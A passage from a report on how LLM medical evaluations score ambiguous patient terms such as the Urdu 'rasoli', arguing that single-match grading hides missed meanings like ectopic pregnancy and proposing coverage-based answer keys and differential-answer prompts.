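If 1,000 such patients asked a model about their rasoli and it always answered "fibroid", it would be right for 600 of them and wrong for 250 women with cysts, 100 with polyps and 50 with ectopic pregnancies. Its single-match score would still be 100 per cent, the same as that of a model that named all four conditions every time. More "rasoli" prompts would not help to rank the two models, because a larger test reduces random error, but the scoring rule gives both models the same mark on every prompt.

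Only the patient-level figures depend on the invented shares. If 90 per cent of patients meant a fibroid, the answer "fibroid" would have a patient-level accuracy of 90 per cent, but its coverage would still be 25 per cent. Coverage is therefore easier to calculate when the frequencies are unknown, but it weights rare and common meanings equally.

Neither coverage nor patient-level accuracy measures how dangerous a missed condition is. The answer "fibroid, cyst, polyp" scores higher on both than "fibroid, ectopic pregnancy", although it leaves out the one condition that could kill the patient within hours. A hospital that wanted to know whether a chatbot was safe would have to count missed ectopic pregnancies separately. It would also need to penalise long lists, because an answer that named every condition in gynaecology would get 100 per cent on all three scores.

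### A recalculated score for the Lahore test

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.82 on 71 prompts, or about 58 credits. Humayun and colleagues name seven terms as polysemous in their main text: "rasoli", "urine area", "taanka" (stitch), "challa rakhwana" (to have a ring placed), "paani ki thaeli" (sac of water), "peedan" (pains) and "gosht ka piece" (piece of meat). If Claude earned credit for all seven by giving only one meaning of each, a stricter grader that required every meaning would remove those seven credits, lowering its score to 51 out of 71, or 0.72.

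This calculation is valid only if each of the seven terms appeared in exactly one prompt, the rest of the sentence left the term's meaning open, Claude received the credit, and Claude named only one meaning. The researchers do not publish the prompts or the mark for each, so nobody outside the team can confirm these assumptions. The last one has the best support, since the researchers report that the models consistently settled on a single meaning.

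The number of terms could also be lower or higher than seven. The researchers describe the omission for only two, "rasoli" and "urine area", but their appendix gives two or more meanings for 13 phrases. No model understood "chota maheena" (small month) or "chhota operation" (small operation), so no model could lose credit on those two, which leaves at most 11.

| Phrases on which Claude loses its credit | Credits left out of 71 | Score |
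|---|---|---|
| None (the published score) | 58 | 0.82 |
| The two with a reported omission | 56 | 0.79 |
| The seven named in the main text | 51 | 0.72 |
| The 11 in the appendix that could have earned credit | 47 | 0.66 |

One of the 11, "baby ko sugar" (baby has sugar), is doubtful because the researchers accepted only diabetes in pregnancy, so by their own standard the phrase had a single meaning. Without it, the lowest score would be 0.68.

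A more lenient grader could give partial credit equal to the share of a term's meanings that the answer covers, so "fibroid" would earn a quarter of a credit for "rasoli". Giving one meaning for each of the seven terms would then earn about 2.8 credits, and Claude's score would be 0.76. If the test had 95 prompts, as one caption in the paper suggests, losing seven full credits would lower the score to 0.75.

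The stricter rule might not change the ranking. The gynaecologist's score of 0.89 for GPT-4o is about 63 credits. If both models lost seven credits, GPT-4o would still lead Claude by 56 to 51. But if Claude had covered every meaning of the seven terms and GPT-4o only one meaning of each, Claude would lead by 58 to 56. The published scores would be the same in both cases. There is no evidence that the second case occurred, and the researchers' description suggests that it did not.

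### How an average hides a weak category

Under the assumptions behind the 0.72, Claude scores zero on the seven polysemous terms and 51 out of 64, or 0.80, on the other prompts. The overall score is close to 0.80 because the polysemous terms make up only a tenth of the test. Even failing all of them cannot lower a model's average by more than ten points. A stricter grader would therefore solve only part of the problem, and the researchers would also need to report the polysemous prompts as a separate group.

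Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) give real figures for this kind of dilution in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*. They had Claude models fill in an American registry of heart procedures from the hospital records of 25 patients. Two trained abstractors, who extract such data by hand, first agreed on the correct answers. They also sorted the questions into six categories by how much interpretation each required.

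For the 157 questions with at least 20 answers, mean accuracy was 91.5 per cent. By category, it ranged from 96.1 per cent for questions about whether a patient had received a drug or had a particular event to 62.0 per cent for questions about when something happened. On one question, which asked the reason for the patient's visit to the catheterisation laboratory, the models were right only 12 per cent of the time. Only four of the 157 questions were about timing, so leaving them out would raise the mean only to 92.3 per cent.

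Accuracy over all 232 questions also depended on how it was averaged. It was 89.6 per cent when every answer counted equally and 84.0 per cent when every question did. Matheson and colleagues explain that the easy questions applied to more patients and so contributed more answers. The same could happen in a test built from real patients' messages, where common, easily understood phrases would far outnumber words like "rasoli".

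The 62 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only four questions and 25 patients. It also does not measure ambiguous wording. The two abstractors agreed on about 98 per cent of answers, so Matheson and colleagues suspected that the models struggled mainly with facts scattered across several, sometimes contradictory, documents. Whatever the cause, the study is good evidence that a high average can hide a weak category.

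In a much larger study, *What Makes a Good Query?*, researchers at J.P. Morgan had GPT-4o answer six rewordings of each of 369,837 benchmark questions and classed each question as safe, borderline or risky by how many of its answers were wrong. A polysemous word raised the odds of a riskier class by only 10 per cent, while lack of specificity more than doubled them. These results might seem to show that polysemy hardly matters.

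However, the researchers judged each answer against the benchmark's own answer. If GPT-4o chose the meaning the benchmark's designers intended and ignored the others, its answer counted as correct. This could explain the weak association, but the association could also really be weak, since the surrounding words usually make a word's meaning clear. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because its scoring, like single match, would miss an ignored meaning.

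### AmbigQA and questions with several answers

The problem is older than today's chatbots. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 14,042 Google search questions that researchers were using to test question-answering systems. Existing tests treated each question as having one answer. Paid workers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer and found more than one for over half of the questions in the development and test sets. For example, the first *Harry Potter* film "came out" on 4 November 2001 at its London premiere and on 16 November in cinemas.

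Min and colleagues scored systems on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's answers that are correct, and recall, or coverage, is the share of the correct answers that it finds. On questions with several answers, their best system had a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent.

Min and colleagues' analysis of 50 randomly chosen questions allows a comparison of single match with full coverage on real data. Of these questions, 28 had several answers. The system found all of them for one question, some of them for 20 and none for seven. It would have scored 21 out of 28 (75 per cent) under single-match scoring, but only one out of 28 (4 per cent) if every answer were required. In 15 of the 20 partly correct cases, the system gave only one answer. Min and colleagues thought that this was arguably the most likely answer in four of the 15 cases, and they saw little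 reason to prefer it in the other 11.

A test with one accepted answer per question can also rank systems in the wrong order. On the original single-answer test, a new system beat an earlier one by 42.2 to 41.5. When Min and colleagues had both systems list several answers without extra training, the new one had a lower F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on questions with several answers (20.7 against 23.2). They suspect the new system was less suited to their method of extracting several answers, so the reversal may not reflect its knowledge.

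Both systems are long out of date, but rankings still change in this way. Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026), in *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, tested four recent models under various settings on five tasks. One task used 302 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A model could list up to seven diagnoses at each attempt, and the researchers counted how many of the expert's possible diagnoses it had found. On four of the five tasks, including this one, the model and settings that led after one attempt no longer led after several. A patient normally sees only one reply, so coverage over several attempts is little guide to what she would read. But the results show that the model with the best first answer does not always find the most possibilities.

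### Synonyms and top-k accuracy

Accepting synonyms does not inflate the score, even though it allows more than one answer. Under the grading instructions in *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), for instance, "IIH" and "pseudotumor cerebri" both count as correct because both name the same condition, raised pressure in the skull without a tumour. In the notation above, M has one member with two names. A grader of the "rasoli" prompt should likewise accept "leiomyoma", the technical term for a fibroid. "Cyst" is a different member of M, so an answer that mentions only cysts leaves out fibroids.

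Coverage scores also need to distinguish different wordings from different meanings, or they may count one meaning twice. Min and colleagues grouped all acceptable names for an answer, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan", and gave credit once per group. Le Bronnec and Yokota had models convert each diagnosis into a code from a standard medical vocabulary, so a rephrased diagnosis received no extra credit. Without a step like these, a model could appear to cover two meanings of "rasoli" by answering "a fibroid or a leiomyoma", which are two names for the same tumor.

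Top-k accuracy, a common score for diagnosis, also gives full credit for one match. The model ranks its guesses and succeeds if the correct diagnosis is among the first k. The ophthalmology study, for example, records whether the right diagnosis is ranked first, second and so on down to fifth. Top-k accuracy differs from single-match scoring because it allows several guesses at one correct answer, rather than giving credit for one guess that matches any of several accepted answers.

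Suppose a scan shows that a woman's rasoli is a cyst, and a model lists "fibroid, cyst". The model fails at top-1 and succeeds at top-2. Under single match, "fibroid" alone would have succeeded, even though she does not have a fibroid. If a test used the true diagnoses of many such women, top-k accuracy would be the proportion of women whose diagnosis is among the model's first k guesses. With the invented shares, "fibroid" would score 60 per cent at top-1, and "fibroid, cyst" 85 per cent at top-2.

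This also gives one-meaning keys a use. Min and colleagues point out that a single accepted answer can be seen as one draw from a range of possible answers. Scoring one answer against one woman's scan is unfair, but scores over hundreds of women would show how often the model's first guess was right. The Lahore test could not work this way because it was built around phrases, not patients with known diagnoses.

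According to *H-DDx* (2025), a framework for grading lists of possible diagnoses, top-k accuracy only checks whether the final diagnosis appears in the list and ignores the rest. A list that contains the right diagnosis and four absurd ones therefore scores as well as one that pairs it with four conditions a doctor should rule out.

Some tests combine top-k accuracy with single match. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025) had models question a simulated patient, order tests and then give a ranked list of diagnoses. If a case had several correct diagnoses, listing any one of them counted as success. A model that found a patient's pneumonia but missed a simultaneous heart attack would therefore get full credit. The omission is arguably worse than with "rasoli", where a woman usually has only one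 of the conditions, because this patient has both.

The number of guesses a test allows can affect scores as much as the choice of model. In *EarlyDx* (2026), a test on emergency-department cases, a small model the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.10 higher than the much larger Nemotron-550B when each could name only one diagnosis. When they could name five, the two tied at 0.54. The small model gave only 1.2 diagnoses on average, so it gained little from the extra guesses. The researchers note that its short lists suit a triage screen with room for one working diagnosis, while longer lists suit a doctor who wants to work through the possibilities. A patient who writes "rasoli" needs a longer list, because nobody has yet established which condition she means.

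### Checking each answer against its own meaning

A stricter design asks a model to answer under each meaning separately and checks each answer against the key for that meaning. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) did this in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, where five models were asked to translate questions about medical records into SQL, a database query language. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" can refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis, and the two give different counts. The researchers spelled out each interpretation for the model and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key for that interpretation.

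Under this rule, a model gets no credit for giving the same answer to every interpretation unless the correct answer is also the same. The equivalent for "rasoli" would be to ask separately what a woman should do if she means a fibroid, a cyst, an ectopic pregnancy, and so on. A model that recommended a routine appointment each time might be right for the fibroid but would be wrong for the ectopic pregnancy.

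The five models were 74.4 per cent accurate in the strict database test, and 95.6 per cent accurate when they gave one answer to each original question and the researchers judged only that answer. Ziletti and D'Ambrosi attribute the difference to the design of the two tests. The database test included less natural interpretations, while a single answer usually followed the model's default interpretation, which tended to be the accepted one.

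The 21-point gap is not a direct estimate of what single-match scoring hides. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference queries for the alternative interpretations, and some of these may be wrong. It was also one of the five models tested and scored highest on the strict test, at 89 to 93 per cent, perhaps partly because its answers were compared with queries it had written. The researchers also supplied the interpretations, so the strict test measures whether a model can answer each one, not whether it would have noticed that there were several.

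In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured both abilities in two current models from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5). They wrote 204 sets of three requests, two that specified an interpretation and one that left it open. One set was about the average rental price per day of a group of films. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the average of their daily prices is $2.00, but the average price divided by the average rental period is $1.50.

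The models were right 80 to 98 per cent of the time when the request specified an interpretation, but they seldom gave both answers when it left the interpretation open. Even in the sets where a model had answered both specific requests correctly, it gave both interpretations for the open request in only 15 per cent (GPT-6 Luna) to 58 per cent (Claude Sonnet 5.5). Most omissions were not due to a lack of ability, because in 72 to 94 per cent of the sets where a model left out an interpretation, it could compute that interpretation when asked for it alone.

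These results help address whether the Lahore study's prompt caused the incomplete answers by asking for one medical term, which the study left open. Xu and colleagues told the models to state any assumption that the request did not settle and to provide queries for other supported interpretations, but the models still often gave only one interpretation. A better prompt might therefore have improved the Lahore answers without making them complete. The comparison is only suggestive, since a choice between two ways of calculating an average is harder to spot than a word with four well-known meanings.

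The same method would work for patients' words. Researchers could send a model three versions of a message, one about a fibroid, one about an ectopic pregnancy and one about a "rasoli". If the model gave good advice on the two named conditions but discussed only fibroids in reply to "rasoli", it would have the medical knowledge but would not have applied it to the ambiguous word. Under single-match scoring, this model would get the same mark as one that knew nothing about ectopic pregnancy.

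### When single-match credit is reasonable

If the context settles the meaning, M has one member and single match gives the same result as coverage. A woman who writes that her stitch has come loose a week after giving birth almost certainly means a suture. A model that also discussed the copper IUD and tubal ligation would only confuse her. Test designers therefore have to judge whole sentences, because a word with three meanings in a glossary may have only one in a given message.

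Single match is also harmless if every meaning leads to the same next step, because such meanings don't count separately under the definition of clinical relevance. How often this happens varies from test to test. *Diverse LLMs or Diverse Question Interpretations?* (2025) reports a manual check of a sample of interpretations that a model generated for yes-or-no questions. For BoolQ, a set of questions typed into a search engine, every valid interpretation led to the same answer. For StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, about a third of the valid interpretations led to a different answer.

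Whether an ambiguous term matters can depend on what the patient asks. "Paani ki thaeli" can mean an ovarian cyst or a fluid-filled fallopian tube. If a woman asks which test she needs, an answer that assumes a cyst does no harm, because the first step for both is an ultrasound scan. If she asks whether she can still become pregnant, the same assumption could mislead her, because a blocked and swollen tube reduces fertility and most simple cysts do not. With "rasoli", the ambiguity matters even when she asks about tests. A scan would help to identify all four possible conditions, but it is urgent if she may have an ectopic pregnancy.

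Single match is a fair measure of vocabulary, provided that researchers describe it that way. It tests whether a model can identify at least one thing patients mean by a phrase. In Lahore, it separated the strong models from the weak ones and showed that none of them could interpret "athra". These findings are useful for judging which models can follow the way patients talk, but they don't establish that a model that recognises a phrase will respond safely to it.

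Single-match scoring can also be fairer than a key that accepts only one meaning, which penalizes models for reasonable answers. Xu and colleagues found 79 questions in BIRD, a widely used database test, that had two valid interpretations but only one accepted answer. The four models scored 25 per cent by BIRD's rules and 57 per cent when either interpretation counted. Many of the answers marked wrong fit the interpretation that the test's writers had not chosen. The 57 per cent is a better measure of whether the answers were defensible, but a model could earn that score without ever telling the user that the question had a second interpretation.

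## Deciding which meanings belong in the answer key

A score that gives full credit for any plausible meaning can make a model look better than it is, but an answer key that accepts too few meanings can make it look worse, as another example from the Lahore study shows. In the researchers' interviews, the phrase "baby ko sugar" (baby has sugar) always meant gestational diabetes, which the mother develops during pregnancy. GPT-OSS interpreted it as low blood sugar in a newborn. Humayun and colleagues explain that they marked this wrong because they accepted only the meanings they had heard in the hospital, however obvious another meaning might be.

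The gynaecologist marked the same answer correct. People in Pakistan use "sugar" to mean both diabetes and blood sugar level. Diabetes and low blood sugar are also connected, since a baby whose mother had uncontrolled diabetes in pregnancy may have low blood sugar soon after birth.

An answer key that lists only one meaning for a phrase gives a model too little credit when the model chooses a second reasonable meaning. A model that happens to choose the key's meaning loses nothing, so the key can also distort comparisons between models. Humayun and colleagues use this problem to explain why the gynaecologist scored GPT-4o and GPT-OSS, though not Claude, higher than they did. But GPT-OSS gained 0.12, or eight or nine answers out of 71, and "baby has sugar" can account for only one of them. The researchers give no other examples, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from second meanings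 and how much from other kinds of leniency.

The researchers gave no credit for a reasonable interpretation of "baby has sugar", while the gynaecologist gave full credit to an answer that left out the usual meaning. A better key would list both meanings and note that which one applies depends on whether the baby has been born. The difference matters because a pregnant woman with diabetes needs tests and treatment over weeks, while a newborn with low blood sugar may need treatment within hours to prevent seizures or brain damage.

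### Myna Bolo and HealthBench

Narrow keys also occur in much larger tests. OpenAI's HealthBench contains 5,000 health conversations and uses rubrics written by physicians for grading. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey, S and colleagues, 2025) used part of it to test Myna Bolo, a WhatsApp chatbot about sexual and reproductive health. The Myna Mahila Foundation, a Mumbai charity, built the chatbot for women in an underserved community in the city.

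The researchers found 637 HealthBench conversations on the subject and used the 330 with a single message. Myna Bolo answered 244. It could not answer the other 86, mainly because they required expert knowledge or concerned places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt or Germany. HealthBench's automatic grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local healthcare providers had rated several of them highly.

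In response to the message "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??", the chatbot Myna Bolo took 48 to mean hours and explained how much bleeding is normal and when to see a doctor. The HealthBench rubric treated 48 as the woman's age and required an explanation of perimenopause, the years before periods stop, so the answer lost credit. Dey and colleagues defend this interpretation of 48 as hours by arguing that the chatbot serves women who have not reached menopause. HealthBench's physicians could not have known this, but the message also didn't specify that 48 was an age. A fairer rubric would have accepted both interpretations and required the warning signs that apply to either.

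In most of the other cases, the question didn't name a country. Someone asked about the law on breastfeeding in public, and Myna Bolo correctly described Indian law, but the rubric required it to mention American legal protections. Another person asked what it costs to have an IUD inserted. Myna Bolo explained that government hospitals in India do it free, but the rubric required American insurance rules and a price in dollars. Like an answer key that lists only one meaning of a term, these rubrics accepted only one way of filling in what the question left open.

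Some of the low marks are easier to defend. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and wanted medicine, perhaps herbal. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and a visit to a doctor. The rubric called for examples of antidepressants, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot should not recommend prescription drugs, but Myna Bolo could have told her that doctors can prescribe effective ones. They also object that a list of high-mercury fish for pregnant women to avoid contains mostly American examples. The list includes shark, which people also eat in coastal India, so a local rubric should keep that warning.

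The study does not show how often HealthBench's rubrics are unfair, because it describes seven cases without counting how many of the 244 answers deserved higher marks. Two of its authors reviewed the answers, and several others work for the charity that built the chatbot. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, add that the study did not assess how well the answers served the women who receive them.

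Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States on whether medical answers should adapt to cultural cues or stay the same across languages. Anthropologists favoured adaptation, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided. Test designers can write a key for "sugar" or "48" without settling that dispute, because what patients mean by a word is a factual question.

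### Collecting and checking meanings

Dey and colleagues would keep HealthBench but add checks for region and date, so that locally valid answers earn credit. For polysemous terms, a designer also needs a list of each term's local meanings. The steps below draw on several studies, but no single study used all the steps.

The designer starts by collecting examples of the word from patients and clinicians. Patients' messages show which meanings are common, but a small sample can easily miss a rare one. If 5 per cent of patients who use a word intend a particular meaning, a sample of 40 uses has a 13 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of missing it. If only 1 per cent intend it, the chance is 67 per cent, and a researcher would need 299 uses to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Most words would have come up in only a few of the Lahore team's 40 consultations, so the team was right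 to rely on clinicians for rare meanings. It also sent the doctors periodic reminders to report new cases.

Researchers should record the whole sentence as well as the word. The doctor who linked "rasoli" to ectopic pregnancy told the Lahore team that some patients say they "had" one, which suggests they were describing a past pregnancy, perhaps while giving their medical history. A past ectopic pregnancy is not an emergency, but it raises the risk of another, so a doctor would want an early scan in the next pregnancy. One translated sentence can't show whether patients also use the word for a current ectopic pregnancy, and the researchers' glossary does not distinguish the two. A good answer key would have separate entries for "I have a rasoli" and "I had a rasoli".

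The designer also has to decide whose speech to collect. Many patients at the Lahore hospital speak Punjabi or Pashto, and staff sometimes rely on a companion to translate. Even English words can have local meanings. When patients there ask "is the growth okay?", they are asking about a possible miscarriage, but a doctor elsewhere might think of a tumour.

Next, several clinicians should list the meanings they know without seeing each other's lists. If one clinician in five knows a meaning, a single clinician has a 20 per cent chance of listing it. The chance that at least one of five clinicians lists it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and with ten it is 89 per cent. A meaning that only one clinician lists should therefore stay on the list until the others have considered it. The clinicians can then discuss their lists, as the Lahore doctors did when a senior colleague explained "athra" to a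 newer one.

Using several clinicians also shows where they disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in judgements, so a few unusually strict or lenient graders were not the main cause of the disagreement.

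Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the question multiplied the odds that physicians disagreed by about 2.5, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. This supports adding context to the question or the key. But unclear questions explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement, so clearer questions would leave most of that variation. The physicians were also judging finished answers, and they might agree more or less often when listing a word's possible meanings.

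### Common meanings and dangerous ones

The designer then has to decide which of the collected meanings to keep. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, provide a detailed set of rules for this. Their system finds the phrases that make a message ambiguous, and they tried it on staged interviews between doctors and patients. Their instructions tell a language model to mark a phrase as ambiguous only if it meets all four of these conditions:

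- The phrase has at least two distinct readings that cannot both be true.
- Both readings are common, and the wording and context strongly support them.
- The choice between them would materially change the clinical understanding, a factual assumption, the likely answer or the follow-up question.
- A knowledgeable doctor or patient would not find one reading clearly dominant.

A second set of instructions, for listing possible readings, tells the model to leave out unlikely edge cases and, when in doubt, to list fewer readings.

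The third condition is close to this report's definition of clinical relevance, but the second and fourth would remove some of the most important meanings. "Rasoli" most often means a fibroid, so a model could reasonably treat that reading as dominant and leave the word unmarked. The ectopic pregnancy reading would also fail because it isn't common. "Baby has sugar" would probably go unmarked for similar reasons. An answer key written with these rules could accept only one meaning for each phrase.

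The rules are better suited to alerting people to ambiguity during a conversation, as Lee and colleagues intended, than to building an answer key. Frequent alerts about unlikely meanings would soon annoy a doctor, but an answer key does not interrupt anyone, so it can include more rare meanings. It is also unclear how well the rules work for medical conversations, because Lee and colleagues present selected examples and do not measure how often the model marked the right phrases.

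A danger-based rule would keep a rare meaning if ignoring it could cause serious harm. One version keeps every meaning m for which p(m) × h(m) exceeds a chosen threshold, where p(m) is the share of patients who intend that meaning and h(m) is the harm if an answer ignores it. The table uses the invented shares from the previous section, and its harm ratings are also invented.

| Meaning of "rasoli" | Share of patients | Harm if ignored | Share × harm |
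|---|---|---|---|
| Fibroid | 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Cyst | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Polyp | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 |

Ectopic pregnancy is the rarest meaning but has by far the highest product of frequency and harm. Even if clinicians rated its harm at 10 instead of 100, its product would be 0.5, equal to that of a cyst and still higher than that of a polyp. Clinicians may still find it hard to agree on such ratings. A simpler rule, without numbers, is to keep every documented meaning that calls for same-day care.

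The key should record the frequency and danger of each meaning separately. Patterson and colleagues point out that the prevalence of a term's meanings matters as much as their number. In medical records, "CCS" can mean cubic centimetres or a score for the severity of chest pain from heart disease, but fewer than 0.1 per cent of mentions refer to the score. A program that always chose cubic centimetres would be right almost every time but miss every score. For patients' words, frequency shows which meaning a model should consider most likely, and danger shows which meanings it must not miss.

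Frequencies also have to come from the setting where the term is used. In an antenatal clinic, "baby has sugar" probably refers to the mother's diabetes, but on a ward for newborns it may more often refer to the baby's own blood sugar.

### Recording the context that settles the meaning

For each meaning, the key should also list the information that would confirm or rule it out. Doctors' own questions are a good source of this. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a patient describes phlegm as "pretty dark", which could mean that it is infected or that it contains blood. The doctor then asks about blood. In another, someone noticed a patient's fever "yesterday", and it later emerges that the fever had lasted several days. A designer could search transcripts for such exchanges and add the possible meanings to the key, along with the question that distinguished them.

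*BanTMedQA* (2026), a test of medical questions in Bangla, gives a similar instruction to the general practitioners who write its reference answers. When a question lacks information, they should state what else they would need to know and not invent assumptions. A practitioner writing the reference answer to "baby has sugar" would therefore ask in it whether the baby has been born.

An entry for the phrase might look like this:

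| | Diabetes in the mother | Low blood sugar in the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of use | Consistent in the Lahore interviews | One gynaecologist considered it plausible |
| Next step | Test and treat the mother | Test the baby's blood and treat promptly |
| Danger if missed | Complications later in pregnancy and at birth | Seizures or brain damage |
| Context that settles it | She is still pregnant | She has recently given birth |

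The evidence for the second meaning is weaker. The gynaecologist accepted it, but Humayun and colleagues do not report that she had heard a patient use the phrase that way. A designer should look for examples, and in the meantime the danger to the baby is a good reason to keep the meaning in the key.

### Why medical dictionaries help only partly

Looking up meanings in a dictionary would be much quicker than collecting them. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), maintained by the US National Library of Medicine, gives each medical concept a code and links that code to the concept's names. Its 2025AB release has 3.49 million concepts and 17.39 million names from 190 vocabularies in 29 languages, according to *Are We Done with UMLS Injection into Language Models* (2026). The UMLS is useful for finding synonyms. Once clinicians have established that "rasoli" can mean a fibroid, for example,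 a designer can use the concept's code to find its other names, such as "leiomyoma".

Going from a patient's word to the right concept is harder. Park, Hartzler and colleagues (2015), in *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, ran 9,657 posts from an online cancer forum through MetaMap, a program that links text to UMLS concepts. Members often used "stage" in one sense, to describe how advanced a cancer was, but MetaMap linked the word to six concepts in similar sentences, including a tumour stage, a general quality and a phase of time. "Rasoli" presents the opposite problem, because patients use the word in several ways but a dictionary might list only "tumour".

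Park and colleagues' automated checks flagged about 49 per cent of MetaMap's 383,572 links as faulty, and 82 per cent of the faults involved a word linked to the wrong concept. Most of these wrong links had little to do with ambiguous medical words. For example, the program often linked the pronoun "I" to iodides or a blood-group antibody, and the verb "saw" to the tool. Inconsistent links like those for "stage" made up about 16 per cent of all the faults. The study is also old, and current language models are unlikely to link the pronoun "I" to a chemical.

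An answer key that accepts only one meaning per term can mark correct answers as wrong. To detect inconsistent links, Park and colleagues assumed that patients used each term consistently and that MetaMap's most frequent link was the right one, so they counted all other links as errors. This worked reasonably well for "blood test", but for "rasoli" it would treat every use for a cyst, polyp or ectopic pregnancy as a mistake.

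Newer studies still report difficulties. *CUICurate* (2026) notes that UMLS concepts can overlap, have ambiguous wording or link to each other inconsistently. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), Cho, Guo and colleagues used a dictionary of 71,386 pairs of everyday and clinical terms to study how clinicians edited medical notes that an AI system had drafted from conversations. When clinicians deleted an everyday term, they added its dictionary equivalent to the same section only about 1 per cent of the time. The rate is low partly because they also shortened and rewrote the drafts, so it doesn't mean that the other pairs were wrong, but it suggests that clinicians seldom translate everyday language word for word.

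One pair was "sugar" and "glucose". The translation is correct, but it would not help with "baby has sugar", because "glucose" does not indicate whether the level is high or low, or whether the problem is the mother's or the baby's.

Dictionaries work better when the meaning is chosen first and the patient's wording is written to match. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) linked the symptoms in patient cases to UMLS concepts, then had a language model write what such a patient might say. Because the intended symptom is known from the start, a grader does not have to guess it. But the method depends on the model knowing how local patients talk, and it may never produce an expression like "athra".

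Formal dictionaries would also miss much of the Lahore vocabulary, since doctors there recognised hardly any formal Urdu terms. Humayun and colleagues therefore favour a locally maintained glossary that a chatbot can consult and staff can update as they hear new expressions. Such a glossary would also be a good starting point for an answer key, provided it lists every meaning of each phrase.

### The objection that almost any word is ambiguous

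Critics could object that a list of meanings has no natural end, because most everyday words allow several interpretations and a determined reader can find more. Lee and colleagues' instructions exclude phrases that are merely broad, yet one of their examples treats "exercised" as ambiguous because it could refer to weightlifting or light stretching. By that standard, a designer could split almost any word into several meanings, and models would lose marks for omitting ones that no patient had in mind.

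The usual reply is that only differences with clinical consequences count, which removes many distinctions. If a patient's knee hurt when she exercised, a doctor may want to know what kind of exercise she did, but the word "exercised" does not need two entries unless the kind would change the advice. In the Lahore glossary, only 13 of just over 70 phrases had two or more medical meanings. That number could be too low, since the researchers did not search systematically for second meanings, but it is not evidence that nearly every phrase is ambiguous.

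Besides weighing clinical consequences, the designer of an answer key needs evidence that patients use a phrase in a given sense, or at least a clinician's judgement that they plausibly could. "Baby has sugar", for example, could literally mean that the baby has diabetes, which is rare in infants but dangerous. Neither the researchers nor the gynaecologist mentions this meaning, but a designer who considered only the consequences would have to include it, along with any other serious condition that the words could describe.

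Under both requirements, the answer key for "rasoli" might also include cancer, because educated patients take the word to mean that. A patient who fears cancer needs a different conversation from one who has been told she has a fibroid. Cancer belongs in the key if the test does not specify the patient's background. It is less clearly required for the Lahore prompts, which described patients with very little schooling.

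Clinicians will still disagree about some meanings. In Borgohain and Mariathas's data, physicians split on about 26 per cent of the cases about emergency referrals, so they may also disagree about which meanings are dangerous enough to include. Designers can mark disputed meanings as acceptable but not required. A model would then lose no points whether or not it asks if the baby has diabetes.

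## Scoring answers that must list several meanings

An answer key with four meanings of "rasoli" makes little difference if the prompt asks for one medical term and the grader stops at the first match. To test whether a model covers what a patient might mean, researchers have to ask for a differential answer, which lists the possibilities and explains how to tell them apart, and then grade the whole answer.

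### Asking for a differential answer

The simplest change to the Lahore prompt would be to replace the "medical_term" field with a list. Each entry would give a possible meaning, the finding or test that would confirm it, and how soon the patient would need care. The word limit would have to leave room for this. The instructions should not reveal how many meanings there are, because a real patient's message wouldn't. Researchers should also use the same format for words with only one meaning in context, to see whether a model invents alternatives.

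Asking a model for a list achieves little if the list earns no credit. In *Artificial Intelligence Clinical Reasoning in Board-Style Clinical Vignettes*, Gjunkshi, Gjunkshi and colleagues (2025) asked four models for a main diagnosis and a ranked differential on ten exam cases. A correct main diagnosis earned two points, and a correct diagnosis that appeared only in the differential earned one. A model with the right main diagnosis could therefore fill the rest of its list with wrong diagnoses and still get full marks.

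The wording of the prompt also affects the results. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested AI systems on 100 cases modelled on real requests from primary care doctors for a specialist's advice. They ran the cases without special instructions and then with prompts that asked for a complete answer in 200 or 500 words. The prompts improved the scores of general-purpose models but lowered those of clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, probably because the tools' makers had already given them suitable instructions. A test of how models interpret patients' words should report results both without a request for several meanings, which is closer to what a patient would receive, and with one, to show what the model can do when asked.

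*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) puts grading criteria into the prompt. It condenses HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 general principles, and a model selects the ones that suit each question. This is a sensible way to improve a chatbot, and the principles are too general to give away an answer. But if the prompt included a specific criterion such as "mentions ectopic pregnancy", the test would only measure whether the model can follow a checklist.

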